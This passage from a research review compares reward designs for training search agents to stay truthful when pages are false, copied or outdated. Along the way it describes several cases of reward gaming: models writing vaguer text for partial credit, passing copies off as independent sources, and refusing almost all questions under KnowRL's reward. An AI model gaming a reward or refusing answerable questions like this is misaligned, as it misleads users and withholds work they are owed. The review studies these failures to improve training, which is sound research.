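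Copying raised the reward because models' own sentences were two to four times as likely as copied ones to lack support. The training probably raised the share of claims that come from the sources, so if the passages had been false, more of the falsehood would have reached the reader. Pham and colleagues similarly write that a copied sentence "inherits its source's reliability". Matches with the reference answers fell, but that isn't evidence that more falsehood reached the reader, because the passages were ordinary and the answers had shrunk to 14 words.

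The table also shows that a grounding reward eliminated refusals in one version and produced them in most answers in another. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training with grounding rewards improved a combined score that includes how well a model's refusals match the cases where evidence is missing.

Other researchers have rewarded agents for staying faithful to their sources as well as for correct answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent by Search-R1's method, with a small added reward when its reasoning followed from the pages it had just retrieved. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning steps that followed from those pages rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the added reward applied from the start of training, the share rose to 76.6%, but accuracy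 was only 43.3%. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent state whether its answer came from the search results or from memory, and rewarded it if the answer matched the source it named. The agent made up evidence in about 4% of runs, compared with 16.0% for Search-R1. An answer copied from a false page would also match the source the agent named.

Both groups tested their agents with an unaltered copy of Wikipedia. The other studies that come close each lack a different part of the experiment. MedAgent-R1's test used irrelevant passages, not false ones, and CANOE's tests counted the false answer as correct. Rousseau and colleagues tested DR-Tulu on false documents but did not compare it with a version from before its reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a reward that discounts copied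 sources, so it does not show what agents learn from an ordinary claim checker.

### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would need to compare four copies of one model that differ only in their reward. One copy would get no reinforcement learning, one an outcome reward, one a grounding reward, and one both rewards. All four would use the same questions, search engine and prompt. Researchers would also need to repeat each training run at least three times, because Yang and colleagues' results varied noticeably between runs.

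The training pages matter as much as the reward. If all of them are accurate, the grounding reward cannot reinforce copying an error, and the experiment measures only whether a general habit of copying carries over to false pages. A second set of runs should therefore introduce errors into a small share of the pages, perhaps 5%, so that the grounding reward favors repeating those errors while the outcome reward does not.

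Testing would use several versions of the same collection of pages:

- no changes
- one false page
- eight echoes of a false claim
- eight echoes of the true claim
- an outdated page alongside the one that replaced it
- no page containing the answer

Some of the repeated claims are true, to catch an agent that has only learned to distrust repetition or short pages. The last version tests whether the agent declines.

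Researchers should measure deference on questions that all four copies answer correctly from the unaltered pages. Yang and colleagues measured it separately for each agent, but a trained agent answers more questions correctly, and the additional ones may be those on which it is easiest to mislead. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two rates near 60%, each copy would need about 1,500 such questions if the samples were independent. Yang and colleagues had 200 to 300. Asking every copy the same questions would reduce the number needed.

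The test should also record how often each copy retrieves the original source, and how often it gives the false answer when it has retrieved that source and when it hasn't. If the grounding reward makes the agent stop searching earlier, the agent will retrieve the original source less often. If the reward teaches the agent to copy a page regardless of what else it has read, the agent will give the false answer more often even after finding the original source. The first problem calls for rewarding the agent for searching further, and the second for rewarding it for comparing pages.

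A simpler version of this test needs no new training. Zhou and colleagues used the same copy of Wikipedia and the same search model as Yang and colleagues, so somebody could run Zhou's agent and a matching Search-R1 agent on the altered collections from *EchoSpec*. Even if the two agents deferred to the altered sources equally often, a stronger grounding reward could still make a difference, because Zhou's extra reward had a weight of only 0.05, against 1 for a right answer, and scored the agent's reasoning instead of its cited claims.

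## Can a reward check whether a claim is true, and not only whether a page says it?

A reward can check whether a claim is true only if it uses something besides the cited page. For a short question, that can be a reference answer. A report has dozens of claims and rarely comes with reference answers, so researchers have checked claims against a judge's memory, the agent's own memory, and web pages that the agent did not choose. All of these can be wrong too, but on different kinds of claims.

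### Judging support first and truth second

The Thinking-supervised Reward Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters that Ma and colleagues trained on data from Tencent's search engine, reads the question, the documents and the answer, and scores the answer one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it decides whether the documents support it, briefly explains why the sentence is true or false, and then rates its truth as 0 or 1.

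It learned this order from human labels on 84,068 sentences. The annotator who judged truth could see the earlier label for support and wrote a reason for each verdict. These reasons help with errors such as saying that Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, when he wrote it in 1948 and published it in 1949. Ma and colleagues argue that a low score without an explanation might teach a model that the document giving 1949 is false, when the real mistake was confusing the date of writing with the date of publication.

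The judge first learned to imitate the labels. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it earned a reward for its own verdicts:

reward = *c* + 0.5 · *f*

Here *c* is the score for the judge's verdict on truth and *f* is the score for its verdict on support. Because annotators had marked about 87% of the sentences as true, Ma and colleagues added a bonus for catching a false sentence and a penalty for missing one. Without these, reinforcement learning made the judge worse at finding false sentences.

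Even the best version of the judge missed most of the false sentences. The published scores imply that it caught about 330 of the roughly 1,120 in the test set, and that it also flagged about 480 true ones. Its F1 score on false sentences, which combines the share it caught with the share of the sentences it flagged that were false, was 0.34. A judge trained only on sentence-level truth labels scored 0.32. Used as a reward, the best judge would give a true sentence 0.94 on average and a false one 0.70, so a false sentence would still get about three quarters as much as a true one.

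Ma and colleagues then trained an answering model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the judge alone and with the judge plus a preference model that rewards useful answers. The table shows how many answers contained no false sentence, according to GPT-4.1. The hard queries had already produced at least one wrong answer, and the ordinary queries came from a public Chinese dataset.

| Reward | Hard queries (94) | Ordinary queries (100) |
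|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48 | 66 |
| Preference model only | 53 | 76 |
| Truth judge only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

On the hard queries, the truth judge alone made almost no difference, and with only 94 queries, even the rise to 59 could be partly chance. The judge helped much more on the ordinary queries, although the average share of true sentences per answer fell slightly, from 90.8% to 89.5%. Adding the preference model raised that share to 94.9%.

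In one example, a document claimed that an e-commerce law makes sellers who fail to deliver pay three to ten times the price, and the answer repeated this. The judge marked the sentence as supported but false, because the law sets no such ratio. A cited-page rule could not have caught this error. The annotators could look such things up, but the judge has no search tool and can only use the documents and what it learned in training. If it had learned that the solvent limit is 5, it could reject the 10 on page A, but if it had learned 10, it would have reason to accept page A's figure and reject the regulator's.

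### Rewarding the agent's own memory

Knowledgeable-R1, a method from *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), trains the answering model to answer from memory when a passage is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to teach this because a model that copies the false passage on every attempt gets a reward of 0 each time and learns nothing.

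Knowledgeable-R1 therefore collects answers in two ways and uses one set twice:

1. The model answers the question several times without the passage.
2. It answers several times with the passage.
3. A program takes the answers from step 1 and calculates how likely the model would be to write them with the passage in the prompt. Training raises that likelihood for the correct ones.

An answer earns a reward if it exactly matches the reference answer. The objective adds up one term for each step:

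objective = *J*(memory) + *J*(passage) + *J*(memory answer with the passage shown)

Each *J* multiplies an answer's advantage by how much more likely the updated model is to write it than the old model was, with a limit on how far one update can go. For the memory term, the program compares answers written without the passage with one another, and for the last term it compares them with answers written with the passage. Answers written with the passage are compared both with one another and with those written without it, which gives the model an extra reason to use a passage that is right.

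Suppose the passage is page A, the true limit is 5, and the model writes 10 on all four attempts with the passage. Without the passage, it writes 5 on three of four attempts. The eight pooled rewards average 0.375, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so each correct answer from memory gets an advantage of +1.29 and each copied 10 gets −0.77. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing 5 even with page A in front of it. If the passage were page C and the model remembered only 10, training would push it towards following the passage.

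CANOE also trained models on false passages, but its answer key matched the passage, while the key here matches the facts. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of questions. The last column covers only questions the model could answer correctly without a passage.

| Method | Correct passages | False passages | False passages, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.0% | 28.0% | 100% |
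| Passage in the prompt, no training | 68.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO with passages | 78.3% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.4% |

Ordinary GRPO, which also had a truthful answer key, more than doubled accuracy when the passage was false. Knowledgeable-R1 added another 13 points and lost about 1 point when the passage was correct, but its gain was uneven. On questions that needed only one fact, it answered 29.4% correctly with a false passage, while the untrained model scored 32.3% with no passage.

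For facts that change, the important case is when the passage is correct and the model's memory is wrong. In that case, Knowledgeable-R1 was right 69.1% of the time on one set of multi-step questions, compared with 72.2% for ordinary GRPO. On single-fact questions, Knowledgeable-R1 did better, with 73.1% compared with 72.0%. Knowledgeable-R1 also reduces the penalty for a wrong answer from memory. In training, that penalty quickly fell to a hundredth of its normal size, so the model gets very little correction for trusting an old memory.

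In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on debates between models, without a reward. It scored 89.6% on correct passages and 41.4% on false ones. Their figures for Knowledgeable-R1 are identical to the original ones, so they are not independent confirmation of its results. Neither method was tested with varying numbers of false passages, and both used passages that came with the benchmarks instead of live search.

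### Checking against pages the agent did not choose

A response receives the binary reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* only if it contradicts nothing in a separate set of web pages. The trained model answers from memory, without searching. Only the checker, Qwen3-32B, uses the pages, comparing the whole response with the eight most relevant extracts.

The researchers chose an all-or-nothing reward because a model can game partial credit. When they rewarded the share of supported claims, the model wrote vaguer text and sometimes added true but irrelevant facts. The table compares the two rewards on Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

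| | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The reward taught the model to leave out what it was likely to get wrong, but did not teach it new facts. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When it had to answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

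In this design the checker picks the pages, so a research agent couldn't choose references because they look convincing, which Nakano and colleagues worried WebGPT would learn to do. But the reward then depends on the checker's pages. Let *a* be the chance that those pages contradict a false claim, and *b* the chance that they contradict the true claim that should replace it. The average reward is 1 − *a* for the false claim and 1 − *b* for the true one, so training favours the true claim only if *a* is larger than *b*.

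With outdated facts, *a* and *b* can be almost equal. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, pages with the current fact reached the top five results 87.1% of the time and pages with the old fact 88.4%. If the checker ignored dates and counted every page with the other fact as a contradiction, the current answer would earn a reward of 0.116 and the old one 0.129. Penalising older pages would raise these rewards to 0.505 and 0.298, which favours the current answer. But "I don't know" would earn 1 either way, so the agent would mainly learn to avoid facts that change.

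A checker that rejects only contradicted claims would usually pass an invented software feature, like the Gaussian keyword in MisKnow-Agent, because hardly any page denies that it exists. Requiring positive support would stop such claims, but would also penalize true claims whose evidence the checker's search missed. A second agent that searches the same polluted pages would pass the keyword under either rule.

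The researchers also collected the pages before training began. If the regulator changed the limit after that, the checker would penalize the new figure until someone updated the collection.

### What factuality rewards pay for in practice

Rewards for truth can also be badly designed, which can matter as much as bad source pages. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods and tested the resulting models on the same questions. None was substantially better than the original model. Two small improvements on biographies were statistically significant, but one of them came from answers a few words long.

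FactGRPO's reward for supported claims also gave credit for true statements on the wrong subject. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* has an expected reward of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 for answering, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below two-thirds. Four of the researchers' training runs ended with the model refusing on 97% to 100% of attempts, although a run that followed the full published procedure did not end this way. In a test of the model that KnowRL's developers released, accuracy on the hard factual questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but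 it refused 93% of the 500 questions, and its number of correct answers fell from 9 to 2.

A third method, FAITH, trains on short reference answers. Biographies shrank from 274 words to 3, and its reward did nothing to restore them.

The choice of evidence also changed the scores more than any training method did. When the researchers checked biographies against web search results, 35.1% of the untrained model's claims passed. When they used the subject's Wikipedia article instead, 14.0% passed, and the ranking of the methods changed. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, 97% of the automatic checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A reward based on this checker would therefore often penalize claims that the evidence supports.

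The study trained each method once, usually with less compute than the original work, and trained FactGRPO for only about a tenth of its published steps. It did not include the binary reward, Knowledgeable-R1 or the Thinking-supervised Reward Model, so it does not show that those fail in the same way. But it does show why a rising reward is weak evidence that accuracy is rising.

### Labelling the truth of research claims

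All of these methods need a source of correct answers, at least when developers test them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how well experts judge whether claims in research reports are true. They gave specialists with PhD-level training claims from reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Some contained an error that the researchers had inserted, such as a reversed cause and effect, and others were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source.

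The experts got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained an inserted error, so if the score counts only whether an expert called a claim supported or unsupported, marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts did not know how many claims contained errors, but the comparison shows that they missed many of them.

The experts did much better as reviewers. In three further rounds, increasingly strong checking agents gave a verdict with evidence, and an expert decided whether to change the existing label. Accuracy rose to 90.9%. Building the final set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim.

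Huang and colleagues used the set to test automatic checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. VeriScore, the checker that supplies FactGRPO's reward, compares claims with short extracts from search results. DeepFact-Eval processes whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE, which also uses search extracts | 55.9% | Negligible |
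| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. The comparison may favor DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised the labels while looking at its arguments. It would also be expensive as a reward. If a developer trained on 1,000 questions with eight attempts each, and every report had 50 claims, one pass would cost $464,000 at these prices, or $84,000 with claims checked in groups of ten.

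A smaller model can also learn to check claims. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to search the web, open pages and decide when to stop, rewarding it mainly for reaching the right verdict on labelled claims. It averaged 70.4% accuracy on six benchmarks. The search tool discarded undated pages and pages published after the claim, to imitate checking the claim when it first appeared, so the results are little evidence of how well the model spots claims that have since gone out of date.

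An imperfect checker can still be useful if its mistakes are random. If it judges both true and false claims correctly 70% of the time, a true claim earns an average reward of 0.7 and a false one 0.3, so training over many attempts favours true claims. But mistakes about a particular page are often systematic. If the checker accepts a convincing false article every time, every attempt that copies the article earns full reward, and with more training the model copies it more reliably.

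### False pages, outdated pages and new facts

The next table applies the methods to three versions of the solvent question. In all of them the true limit is now 5 and the agent has found a page that gives 10. In the first column the limit was always 5, so the page was never correct. In the other two the regulator lowered the limit from 10, in one case before the model's training data ended and in the other after.

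| Where the reward finds the truth | False page | Outdated page, change before training ended | Outdated page, change after training ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's memory (Thinking-supervised Reward Model) | Can reject 10 | Can reject 10 if the judge recalls the new limit | Likely to pass 10 and reject 5 |
| The agent's memory (Knowledgeable-R1) | Trains the agent to write 5 | Trains the agent to write 5 if it sometimes recalls it | Agent may ignore a page that gives 5 |
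| Other pages (binary reward) | Rejects 10 if those pages give 5 | May reject both figures unless the checker reads dates | Same, if the pages are recent enough |

A judge that checks claims from memory works best on plainly false pages about long-stable facts that the model has learned. Facts that have changed are harder to check. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that open models often answer with an old fact even though they also learned the newer one. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. A judge that works from memory should therefore at least see the current date, which adds only a few words to the prompt.

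Separate pages can correct an outdated memory, but finding the right page isn't enough. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), two Qwen models read sets of statements that included the latest version of a fact. Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete version of that fact made both models less accurate, and every answer that went from right to wrong switched to the obsolete value. The test used synthetic data and only these two models, but a checker that is a language model could make the same mistake when its search returns both page A and page C.

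For facts newer than the model, a judge that relies on memory can be worse than the grounding reward it was supposed to improve. A cited-page rule gives full marks to an agent that reads page C and writes 5. A judge that learned 10 could mark that answer down on every attempt, and training would steer the agent away from the regulator's notice. A developer could limit this by using the judge's memory only against pages older than its training data. The judge would then accept what newer pages say, which protects real updates but also lets through false pages published after that date.

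## Can a reward teach agents to report disagreement, weigh sources or decline to answer?

A developer who can't check whether a claim is true can still check how an agent handled the pages it read, for example whether it told the reader that two of them disagree. Rewarding agents for how they handle sources has made them cite more sources, search further and repeat false claims less often. But the trained agents still ignore many conflicts, and they abandon about 30% of their correct answers when eight pages repeat a false claim.

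### Six checks on an answer's sources

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* introduces a six-layer decision tree. A judge model reads the question, every page the agent retrieved, and the answer. It checks the answer's main claim one layer at a time and stops at the first failure.

| Layer | What the answer has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a page that exists and is about the claim |
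| 2 | Rely on at least two cited sources that support the claim |
| 3 | Cite sources with at least two different evidence roots |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict among the retrieved pages |
| 5 | If the pages agree, claim no more and no less than they support. If they conflict, name which source holds which position |
| 6 | If the pages conflict, weigh them by authority, date and consistency, or explain why the evidence can't settle the matter |

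The answer's label is the number of the layer it failed, or 7 if it passed every layer that applied. Layer six applies only when the pages conflict. The reward is

reward = (label − 1) / 6

which runs from 0 for label 1 to 1 for label 7. The calculation doesn't use a reference answer.

The next table applies the tree to the solvent limit, assuming that each agent retrieved only the pages it cites.

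| Report | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5, from memory, no citation | 1 | 0 |
| 5, citing page C, the regulator's notice | 2 | 0.17 |
| 10, citing page A, the outdated article | 2 | 0.17 |
| 10, citing page A and its copy, page B | 3 | 0.33 |

The false report with two citations earns twice as much as the true report with one. If the judge failed to notice that page B copied page A, the false report would also pass layer three and earn even more. Because the two pages agree, it would probably pass the remaining layers too and earn 1.

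The agent that found page C has little chance of doing better. Most accurate pages about a legal limit take the number from the regulator, so citing a second page adds no new root, and the answer fails layer three. The paper calls the highest label that a truthful answer can reach with a given set of pages the "honest ceiling". When all the support comes from one root, the ceiling is 3, which is a reward of 0.33.

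The researchers applied the tree to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All 256 had passed the service's check against known answers, so an outcome reward would have given them all full marks.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several sources, but only one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Ignored a conflict | 32 | 12.5% |
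| Mentioned a conflict without properly naming the sources on each side | 16 | 6.3% |
| Overstated or understated what agreeing pages support | 9 | 3.5% |
| Weighed the sources badly | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every layer | 85 | 33.2% |

Of the 85 answers that passed every layer, only 5 drew on pages that conflicted. The data come from one service and are mostly in Chinese, and the researchers warn against assuming that other services would show the same rates.

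### Training on the six-layer score

Running a large judge on every training attempt would be expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge. Real answers provided too few examples of the later layers. One set yielded 2,636 examples for layer one but only 72 for naming the sources in a conflict. So the researchers took real searches, added pages that confirmed, copied or contradicted the main claim, and rewrote each answer so that it either failed at a chosen layer or passed every layer that applied.

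At first, a simple rule based on date format, text length and leftover web clutter found 90.5% of the added pages with no false alarms. A judge could have learned to spot these pages instead of copies and conflicts, so the researchers matched each added page to the layout of the pages around it. After training, the small judge gave exactly the right label to 83.9% of 1,160 test answers, up from 38.3%.

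The researchers then used its score as the only reward for another model, Qwen3-8B. They fixed the retrieved pages, so the model could change only how it wrote the answer. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the same six layers to label answers to 512 questions before and after 200 training steps. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
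|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |

Much of the gain came from learning to cite. If the 166 answers that no longer received label 1 had scored like the answers that already had valid citations, the mean would have risen to about 3.77, a rise that would account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

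Handling of conflicts improved less. The share of answers with full marks doubled from 4.9% to 9.8%, mainly because more answers reached the later layers. Among answers that reached layer four, the share that ignored a conflict fell from 39% before training to 35% after, and the share with full marks stayed at about 16%. The before and after groups contain different questions, so this comparison is rough.

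A model can also raise its label by making copies look like independent sources. To catch this, the researchers planned to check for answers with higher labels than their pages could honestly support. Such a label would mean that the judge had missed a copy or that the model had learned to pass copies off as confirmation. The paper gives no results for this check, so either cause could explain some of the rise in the mean. The reward model and the final judge also follow the same instructions, so both would measure the effect of a flaw in those instructions as progress.

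The researchers say the score measures how well an answer uses the retrieved pages, not whether the answer is true. They recommend using it with a correctness check, and do not claim that the training run improved task performance.

### Claims that some pages support and others contradict

The tree gives one label to a whole answer, but a report can handle one conflict well and ignore another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure each claim separately. A model splits the response into claims and compares every claim with every page, marking the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim has a conflict if at least one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. One version of the score is the share of claims with a conflict. The other is an average over claims of

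contradicting pages / (supporting pages + contradicting pages)

Lower is better in both. A page counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, which favours claims that mention both sides. For example, "Doctors recommend the vaccine for most people, but not for those with severe allergies" gets support from pages that recommend the vaccine and from pages that list the exceptions.

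Here is how the score treats four claims about the solvent if the agent retrieved pages A, B and C.

| Claim | Supporting pages | Contradicting pages | Conflict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 10 | A, B | C | Yes | 0.33 |
| The limit is 5 | C | A, B | Yes | 0.67 |
| The limit was 10 in 2019 and is 5 now | A, B, C | None | No | 0 |
| The limit is 50 | None | A, B, C | No | 1 |

The claim that explains the change gets the best score, as intended. But the ratio counts a copy as a separate page, so the true figure of 5 scores worse than the outdated 10. The simple share of conflicts gives the invented figure of 50 a perfect score, because no page supports it. A developer who rewards a low share of conflicts would therefore also need to reward support.

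Models can identify these conflicts well. On a test set of 2,293 claims, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90.1% of the conflicts, and 98.0% of the claims it flagged did contain a conflict. When Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors by hand, they traced 28 to wrong labels in the test set, some of which were out of date.

Getting models to write about conflicts is harder. The researchers gave three models contradictory pages on 100 contested subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. Without advice about conflicts, 51.3% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims had a conflict. Detailed rules about hedging and naming sources lowered this only to 50.2%, and with the same rules Qwen3-32B's share rose from 53.9% to 55.8%.

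The scoring may be part of the reason. Splitting "A reports X, and B reports Y" produces two claims that each take one side, and the score can count both as conflicts. Layer five of the tree requires an answer to name who holds which position. If an agent were trained on both scores, the same sentence could raise one and lower the other.

Liu and colleagues showed models the conflicts in their own answers and let them answer again, rather than using the score as a training reward. They tested this on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, with ten pages from Google for each question. It raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.1 points over answering from the pages once, while only advising the models to weigh the evidence added 0.3 to 1.9 points. On questions with a detected conflict, the models corrected 37% to 74% of their wrong answers and made 1.6% to 3.9% of their right answers wrong. In one case,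 the model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages claimed that chewing was illegal too.

Each claim is compared with each page, so a report with 50 claims and 20 pages needs 1,000 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours to check the test set, which has one claim per item. That is 9.7 seconds per claim. At that speed, one training pass over 8,000 reports of 50 claims each would take 45 days if the checks ran one after another.

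### Hedging and false balance

False balance means presenting a weak source and a strong one as equally credible. To see whether these scores discourage it, suppose that two laboratories each sampled a town's water and found 3 micrograms of solvent per litre, while a blog reports 30 and cites no source. An agent retrieved all three pages, and its answer cites every source it mentions. The last column gives the ratios if the model treats each answer as one claim.

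| Answer | Reward from the tree | ConflictScore ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3, without mentioning the blog | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Estimates range from 3 to 30, without naming who gave which | 0.67 | 0 |
| The laboratories found 3 and a blog gives 30, with no preference | 0.83 | 0 |
| The laboratories found 3, and are more reliable than the blog because they took measurements | 1.00 | 0 |

The first answer is correct but gets the worst score in both columns. Cattan and colleagues, who sorted search results by type of conflict, held that the right response to misinformation is to ignore the wrong source. The second answer could leave a reader thinking the true figure is about 15, yet it scores better than the first. The third answer is a clear case of false balance, but it loses only a sixth of the reward under the tree and nothing under ConflictScore.

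A developer could let an answer pass layer four if it ignored only a clearly unreliable page. The judge would then have to assess reliability before looking for conflicts, which the current tree doesn't do until layer six. ConflictScore could weight pages differently. Liu and colleagues tried a simple version of this, in which a model first rated how trustworthy each page was. This raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

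An agent could also learn to hedge everything. When the pages agree, an answer that adds needless doubt to a well-supported fact fails layer five of the tree and earns 0.67 instead of 1. The researchers also found that about 81% of their early training examples of bad weighing used emphatic or absolute wording, which could have taught the reward model to mark down confident language however well an answer weighed its sources. They rewrote the examples in a neutral tone. ConflictScore has no comparable protection, so an agent could lower its score by writing vaguely or by leaving out every figure that its sources dispute.

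### Trusting prestige

In layer six, the judge ranks official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. The judge also considers dates, whether a source uses its terms in the same sense as the claim, and whether it offers direct evidence or a prediction. These criteria correctly favour the regulator's notice on the solvent limit.

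The ranking is less reliable for facts that no official body decides. If a chemist's blog documented a misprint in a regulator's table of measurements, an agent that believed the chemist could lose reward. The judge also sees the authority level that comes with each page, which the researchers call "operational rather than universal". A false page with a high level would benefit from it. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents repeated false documents more often when the invented publisher looked authoritative, and this reward could strengthen that tendency.

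An agent can also pass layer six without choosing a side, by stating that the evidence can't settle the question and what is missing. It then doesn't have to defer to a famous name. But this answer earns the same reward as a correct choice, so an agent that often trusts the wrong source has an incentive to claim that the evidence is insufficient. Only the judge can prevent this, by recognising when the evidence was good enough.

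### Training collections with a known right response

The tree scored answers written from fixed pages, so the model could not learn to look for better pages. In *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues also trained the search. They found that echoes mislead agents mainly by keeping the original source out of the search results. Their training method starts with questions whose answer appears in a known Wikipedia passage, then changes the document collection in ways that determine the right response.

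| Change to the collection | Rewarded response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the original passage | The original answer |
| Add echoes of a false answer | The original answer |
| Add echoes of the true answer | The original answer |
| Edit the original passage to give a different answer | The new answer |
| Remove the passages that contain the answer | Decline |

The false and true echoes have identical wording except for the answer. An agent therefore has to find the original passage, because it can't learn to recognise false claims by their style or to distrust whatever is repeated.

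Before training, the models rarely searched past the first results, so reinforcement learning had little of that behavior to reward. The researchers therefore had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, search with a hint that listed the articles leading to the answer. They kept the runs that reached the original passage or, if it was missing, declined to answer after at least three searches. They then deleted the hints and fine-tuned the agent to imitate the resulting 3,582 examples.

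Reinforcement learning came next, with this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, original passage retrieved | 1 |
| Declined, evidence missing | 1 |
| Right answer, original passage not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Declined, evidence available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −*λ* |

The agent also gets a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the original passage and the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or declines, so it encourages searching without affecting that choice.

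The penalty *λ* sets how sure an agent should be before it answers. Suppose it has retrieved the original passage and its answer is right with probability *p*. Declining earns 0. Answering earns, on average,

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*λ*) = *p*(1 + *λ*) − *λ*

which is above 0 only if *p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 0.1 the agent should answer if it is more than 9% sure, with *λ* = 1 if it is more than 50% sure, and with *λ* = 3 if it is more than 75% sure. A penalty of 3 would suit a reader for whom a wrong safety limit does three times as much harm as a right one does good. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 in their main runs and tried nothing above 0.2, so nobody has tested the method with these stricter thresholds.

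An agent that hasn't found the original passage can't tell whether the passage is missing or its search failed. If the chance that the passage is missing is *d*, declining earns *d* on average. Answering earns at most 0.25 × (1 − *d*) − 0.1 × *d* on average, which assumes the agent is always right when the passage exists. Declining has the higher expected reward when *d* is above about 19%. The passage was missing in about one in eight training runs, and the share must have been higher among runs in which the agent hadn't found it. The reward therefore gives the agent good reason to decline after an unsuccessful search, although *λ* is small.

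### How normalisation erases the penalty

The last step in calculating a GRPO advantage, dividing by the group's standard deviation, cancels *λ* when no attempt in the group is right.

Suppose a group has *G* attempts, of which *k* decline and earn 0, while the rest are wrong and earn −*λ*. The average reward is −*λ*(*G* − *k*)/*G*, and the standard deviation is *λ*√(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels *λ*, so declining gets an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and a wrong answer gets −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)), whatever the penalty. The table shows this for six attempts, of which two decline and four are wrong.

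| *λ* | Declined, average subtracted | Wrong, average subtracted | Declined, also divided | Wrong, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 1 | +0.67 | −0.33 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 3 | +2.00 | −1.00 | +1.41 | −0.71 |

When no attempt in a group is right, a penalty *λ* of 0.1, meant to discourage guessing only slightly, pushes the agent towards declining as strongly as a penalty of 3. *λ* keeps some influence when some attempts are right, because the reward for a right answer doesn't change with it, but on hard questions most groups contain no right answer. After only 50 training steps with *λ* = 0.1 and ordinary GRPO, the agents declined 61% to 79% of questions they could have answered.

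Yang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average and leaving out the division. In smaller runs without the imitation stage, raising *λ* from 0 to 0.2 then led the agent to decline 44.9% of questions when evidence was missing, up from 31.3%. Accuracy on the unaltered collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

### What the training changed

The next table compares each model before training and after both stages. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B after training are averages over three runs, and the others come from one run each.

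| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference, one echo | 40.7% → 15.3% | 41.9% → 14.3% | 37.3% → 11.1% |
| Deference, eight echoes | 62.5% → 30.4% | 58.8% → 28.9% | 70.0% → 30.6% |
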